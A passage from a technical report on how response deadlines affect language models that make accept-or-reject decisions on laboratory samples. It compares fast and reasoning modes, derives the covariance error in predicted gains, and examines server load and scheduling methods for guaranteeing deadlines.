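The first study did not penalize late decisions. Haiku made 1,200 decisions in each mode, and reasoning cut its average loss from 0.268 in fast mode to 0.057. The model could ask to continue work on the sample, even though too little time remained to do so. Most of the fast-mode loss (0.189) came from asking to continue when it should have accepted, and reasoning reduced this part to 0.043. The prompt did not say that the decision was final, so the model had to work that out from the cutoff time and the length of each action. Much of the improvement therefore came from noticing that too little time remained. Higher reasoning settings brought no detectable further gain but raised the 99th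 percentile of response time from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds.

The second study added deadlines and allowed the model only to accept or reject each sample. Haiku answered the same 600 new decisions at each of five deadlines, with a fresh response each time, and the simulator scored whichever action the software carried out. With 60 seconds allowed, thinking mode scored 0.123 more per decision than fast mode. With 2.1 seconds, close to thinking mode's median response time, the advantage was 0.005. In one case, where p was 0.9998, fast mode wrongly rejected the sample after 0.9 seconds. Thinking mode correctly chose to accept it after 3.7 seconds, but the software had already rejected it.

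These deadlines ran from the moment the program sent its request. In a real laboratory, the deadline runs from the moment the measurement becomes available, so Barazandeh and colleagues repeated the study that way. With a 2.1-second deadline, at least 96.5 per cent of answers in both modes were then late, mainly because the program kept its requests at least 6 seconds apart. The model's speed made almost no difference. As in driving software, limiting the time for one stage is of little use if the data is delayed at another.

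Neither effect appeared clearly in Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more expensive model. Its average loss was 0.062 without reasoning and 0.047 with it, and the advantage of reasoning grew by 0.015 between the 2.1-second and 60-second deadlines. The confidence intervals for both the difference in loss and the growth in advantage included zero. Sonnet's quick answers were already about as good as Haiku's reasoned ones, which may have left less room for improvement. The intervals also include effects of a few hundredths, so the study does not show that answering with and without reasoning are equivalent.

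### The covariance between lateness and value

Multiplying the fraction of answers that arrive on time by the average value of all answers overstates a model's benefit when its late answers are better than its on-time ones. Suppose half the answers arrive on time, and the average answer is worth 0.2 more than the fallback. The predicted gain is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per decision. But if the on-time answers are worth 0.05 more than the fallback and the late ones 0.35 more, the average is still 0.2, and the system gains only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 per decision because it can't use the late answers.

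To find the error in general, let t be the share of answers on time, and let v_on and v_late be the average gains of on-time and late answers. The average gain of all answers is t × v_on + (1 − t) × v_late. The prediction multiplies this by t, whereas the system actually gains t × v_on. Subtracting one from the other gives

overestimate = t(1 − t)(v_late − v_on).

In the example, the overestimate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, the gap between 0.1 and 0.025. This equals −Cov(T, v), where T is 1 for an on-time answer and 0 for a late one, and v is the answer's gain. The covariance is negative when the more valuable answers tend to be late. If some answers are unusable, the overestimate is multiplied by the share that are valid.

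The product is correct only if lateness and value are uncorrelated. Chen and colleagues' 1995 formula similarly required lateness and poor plans to be independent. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes a related point about token limits, and models correct, incorrect and unfinished answers together.

To measure the error, Barazandeh and colleagues collected one fast and one reasoned answer to each of 1,200 new decisions, with 60 seconds allowed. They then replayed the recorded arrival times against shorter deadlines, which kept the answers fixed while the deadline changed. At 2.1 seconds the results were:

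| | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on time | 96% | 45% |
| Average gain, all answers | 0.050 | 0.161 |
| Average gain, on-time answers | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Average gain, late answers | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| Predicted gain per decision | 0.048 | 0.073 |
| Actual gain per decision | 0.049 | 0.023 |

Reasoned answers that arrived late were worth about five times as much as those that arrived on time. Thinking mode ranked first by the product, although fast mode's actual gain was about twice as large. Some of the error came from mixing different kinds of decision. When Barazandeh and colleagues compared only decisions from the same process and batch with the same number of measurements, the predicted gain for thinking mode fell to 0.047, still twice the actual gain. In this comparison, the product overstated thinking mode's advantage over fast mode by 0.024 per decision (95 per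 cent confidence interval 0.017 to 0.032).

The fallback explains much of the pattern. It rejects the sample, so only an acceptance can add value, and Haiku took longer to accept (a median of 4.6 seconds) than to reject (2.0 seconds). In thinking mode, 8 per cent of the 543 answers that met the deadline accepted the sample, compared with 28 per cent of the 657 late ones. The late acceptances were also worth more, at about 0.89 each compared with 0.61. Of the on-time answers, 96 per cent contained no reasoning. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning gained 0.53 on average, but all of them were late.

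The replay cannot show that reasoning caused the higher value of late answers, because decisions that need more reasoning may also offer more to gain. Barazandeh and colleagues grouped decisions by how close p was to 0.5 and found that late answers were still worth more, but p may not reflect everything that makes a decision hard for a language model.

### How far the result carries

A repeat on 300 new decisions reproduced the overestimate (0.019, interval 0.004 to 0.034) but not the ranking of the modes. This time thinking mode delivered 0.025 more per decision than fast mode, with an interval that included zero. The evidence that the product is misleading is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Haiku should answer quickly at this deadline.

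The size of the error depends on the deadline. The factor t(1 − t) is largest when half the answers are late, which is nearly the case for Haiku at 2.1 seconds. At 4 seconds the overestimate was larger still, because the gap in value between late and on-time answers was wider. At 10 seconds the overestimate almost disappeared, since only 4 of the 1,200 reasoned answers were late. Under the 35-second limit of the real reaction, Haiku would rarely have been late at the speeds measured here.

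The direction of the error depends on the fallback. When Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers, treating each late one as a decision to accept the sample, the product understated thinking mode's advantage at 4 and 6 seconds. This unsafe fallback also greatly increased the penalty for lateness. At 2.1 seconds in the original run, thinking mode's disadvantage grew from 0.025 to 0.222 per decision.

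A model might answer differently if told it has 2.1 seconds rather than 60. In a later check on 240 decisions, stating the real deadline changed the value delivered by Haiku's thinking mode or by Claude Opus 5.5 by at most about 0.02, although the intervals included changes of up to 0.048.

A comparison of four Claude models shows how strongly the best choice depends on the deadline. The 480 decisions included far more difficult ones than the other studies, and always making the best decision would have gained 0.476. The gains delivered by each deadline were:

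| Model and mode | 2.1 s | 4 s | 10 s | 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, fast | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking | 0.062 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Sonnet 5.5, fast | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.420 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.439 | 0.454 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking, with faster output at twice the price | 0.217 | 0.438 | 0.457 | 0.461 |

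Opus had almost the best answers but delivered the least with a 2.1-second deadline. It chose correctly on 88 per cent of the hardest decisions, but its median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 seconds on the hardest. But the multiplication error did not always matter for the choice of model. Barazandeh and colleagues used each method to choose a model from half the decisions, then tested the choice on the other half. The two methods led to different results in only 4 of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value, and none of those differences was clearly above zero.

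A laboratory could also request answers from both modes at once, using the reasoned answer if it arrives in time and the fast one otherwise. Like an anytime algorithm, this usually gives the system a usable answer by the deadline. On recorded answers, this approach gained 0.008 more per decision than the better single mode, averaged over five deadlines, at 1.78 times the cost of thinking mode alone. In a live test on 600 new decisions, the gain was 0.0125, but the interval included zero.

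All these decisions were synthetic, and each was a single choice to accept or reject. A real sample might have faults outside the 42 listed states, and an agent that runs a whole experiment makes decisions that affect one another. The studies also don't support using a language model where the exact calculation is available. On 240 earlier decisions, a rule that accepted only when p was at least 0.98 lost 0.037 on average, compared with 0.054 for Haiku with a medium reasoning setting. Rejecting every sample lost 0.202, slightly less than Haiku's fast mode at 0.225.

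### Fifty-six requests on one server

Most of the Haiku studies sent one request at a time, but many instruments in a laboratory may share a server. Barazandeh and colleagues therefore ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on a single graphics processor and sent it bursts of 8 or 56 simultaneous requests. In each burst they scored six requests, all in the same mode, and used the others only to create load. They repeated the experiment in 12 separate server sessions, which gave 72 scored answers for each combination of mode and load. The deadline was 45 seconds after the start of the burst.

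For the reasoned answers, the averages were:

| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Start of burst to first token (s) | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Generating the answer (s) | 37.3 | 77.4 |
| Total (s) | 39.4 | 87.4 |
| Tokens per answer | 1,359 | 1,430 |
| Speed of each answer (tokens per second) | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Output of the whole server (tokens per second) | 140 | 438 |
| Valid answers within 45 seconds | 79.2% | 1.4% |

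The server produced three times as many tokens per second, yet almost none of the reasoned answers met the deadline. A processor of this kind generates tokens for many requests together, which raises the total output but slows each answer. An answer of n tokens that starts at time t₀ and grows by r tokens per second meets a deadline s if

n ≤ r(s − t₀).

With 8 requests, the model can generate about 35.8 × (45 − 2.1) ≈ 1,540 tokens before the deadline. With 56 requests, it can generate about 610, but half the reasoned answers were longer than about 1,260 tokens. Fast answers were seven tokens long and all arrived in time, after an average of 14.2 seconds at high load.

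With 8 requests, thinking mode scored 0.087 less per decision than fast mode because some of its answers were late. With 56 requests, the delay widened the gap to 0.284, and thinking mode's average score was about what the laboratory would have got by rejecting every sample without a model.

A test on an idle server would have missed this. With only one request running, the server generated 39 tokens per second. If the first token appeared after 2 seconds, the server could generate nearly 1,700 before the deadline. Applying the 3/n rule to thousands of requests run one after another would give a bound only for an idle server. The operational profile should include load as well as the mix of decisions, as the Mars Pathfinder team found when data rates on Mars exceeded those in its tests.

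Late answers would cluster in busy periods, much as a car's late answers may cluster at crowded junctions. In a laboratory that relied on reasoned answers, almost every sample on every instrument would then be rejected at the same time. A reliability estimate that treated the instruments as independent would not predict this loss.

The experiment does not show how often such periods occur. Barazandeh and colleagues built the bursts because 56 simulated laboratories, running without reasoning, did not fully load the processor in ordinary operation. Real requests would usually arrive at different times and might delay one another less. In a separate check on Anthropic's own service, Haiku's median response time did not rise when the rate increased from 0.5 to 5 requests a second. In one of the busier periods, however, the 90th percentile for fast mode was 4.6 seconds, compared with 1.4 to 1.9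 in the others. Users of a shared service cannot control the load from other customers.

### Can serving software guarantee a deadline?

A laboratory needs a complete answer before it can act, but much of the software that schedules language-model requests aims at a different kind of deadline. In *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference*, for example, Bari, Hegde and de Veciana (2025) reduce the wait for the first token while limiting the gaps between later ones, which suits a person who reads the answer as it appears.

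*VelServe* (2026) also scores whole answers, but its deadline grows with their length. In one comparison, each token after the first adds 150 milliseconds to the time allowed, so an answer of 1,260 tokens would have more than three minutes. At 17.4 tokens per second, a typical reasoned answer from the overloaded Qwen server would meet this deadline if its first token came soon enough, but it would miss the laboratory's deadline by more than half a minute.

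A language-model server keeps its working data for each unfinished answer in a memory called the key-value cache. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) reports that when the expected workload exceeds this memory, no scheduling method can stop delays from growing without limit.

Even on a server with spare capacity, a worst-case time bound is hard to obtain because the length of an answer is unknown until the model finishes it. *TimeBill* (Fan, Zou and Ma, 2025) uses a small language model to predict the length of each answer, then converts the prediction into seconds with a formula fitted to measured running times. If the answer would be late, the method discards part of the cache. This speeds up the server by leaving it less data to read, but may make the answer worse. An answer longer than predicted can still miss its deadline.

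*Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) sets its deadlines by running each of three Llama 3 models 300 times and using each model's slowest run as its limit. The limit is 186 milliseconds for the smallest model and 613 for the largest. If runs are independent and conditions stay the same, the next run has about a 1 in 300 chance of taking longer. By the 3/n rule, 300 runs support only the claim that the true chance is below 1 per cent, and it could be much higher on a busier computer. The program needs its separate routine for missed deadlines because later runs could exceed the measured limit.

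Relying on a language model to track its own deadlines is unreliable. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimated the duration of their own tasks by a factor of four to seven. *Timely Machine* (2026) trains a model to check its remaining time with a tool. The trained model finished more answers on time, but on difficult tasks it was not significantly more accurate than other models.

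Reserving capacity comes closest to guaranteeing that deadlines are met. *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners* (Tsai, 2026) describes a guard for servers on which a learned program decides which requests to admit. As in the Simplex design, the guard does not rely on the complex component. It admits a fixed number of priority requests in each period, whatever the learned program proposes, and runs them first. In 40 runs with a deadline of 1.82 seconds, none of the priority requests was late, while 86 to 94 per cent were late without the guard.

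The argument depends more on the guard's structure than on these runs, because ten runs under each condition support only the claim that the failure rate is below 31 per cent. The argument assumes that the server has enough capacity for the reserved requests and that there is an upper bound on the time each one takes. When Tsai reserved 19 per cent more than the server could handle, 69 per cent of the priority requests were late. The guard cannot enforce a target such as "95 per cent of answers within two seconds" one request at a time, because the target applies to the requests as a group.

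A laboratory could meet the second condition by capping the number of tokens in each answer, as Tsai did. In the main tests, the answers were about 16 tokens long, enough for "accept" or "reject". Qwen3-8B's reasoned answers averaged about 1,400 tokens, and a cap low enough to guarantee that they arrive on time from a busy server would cut off most of them before the decision.
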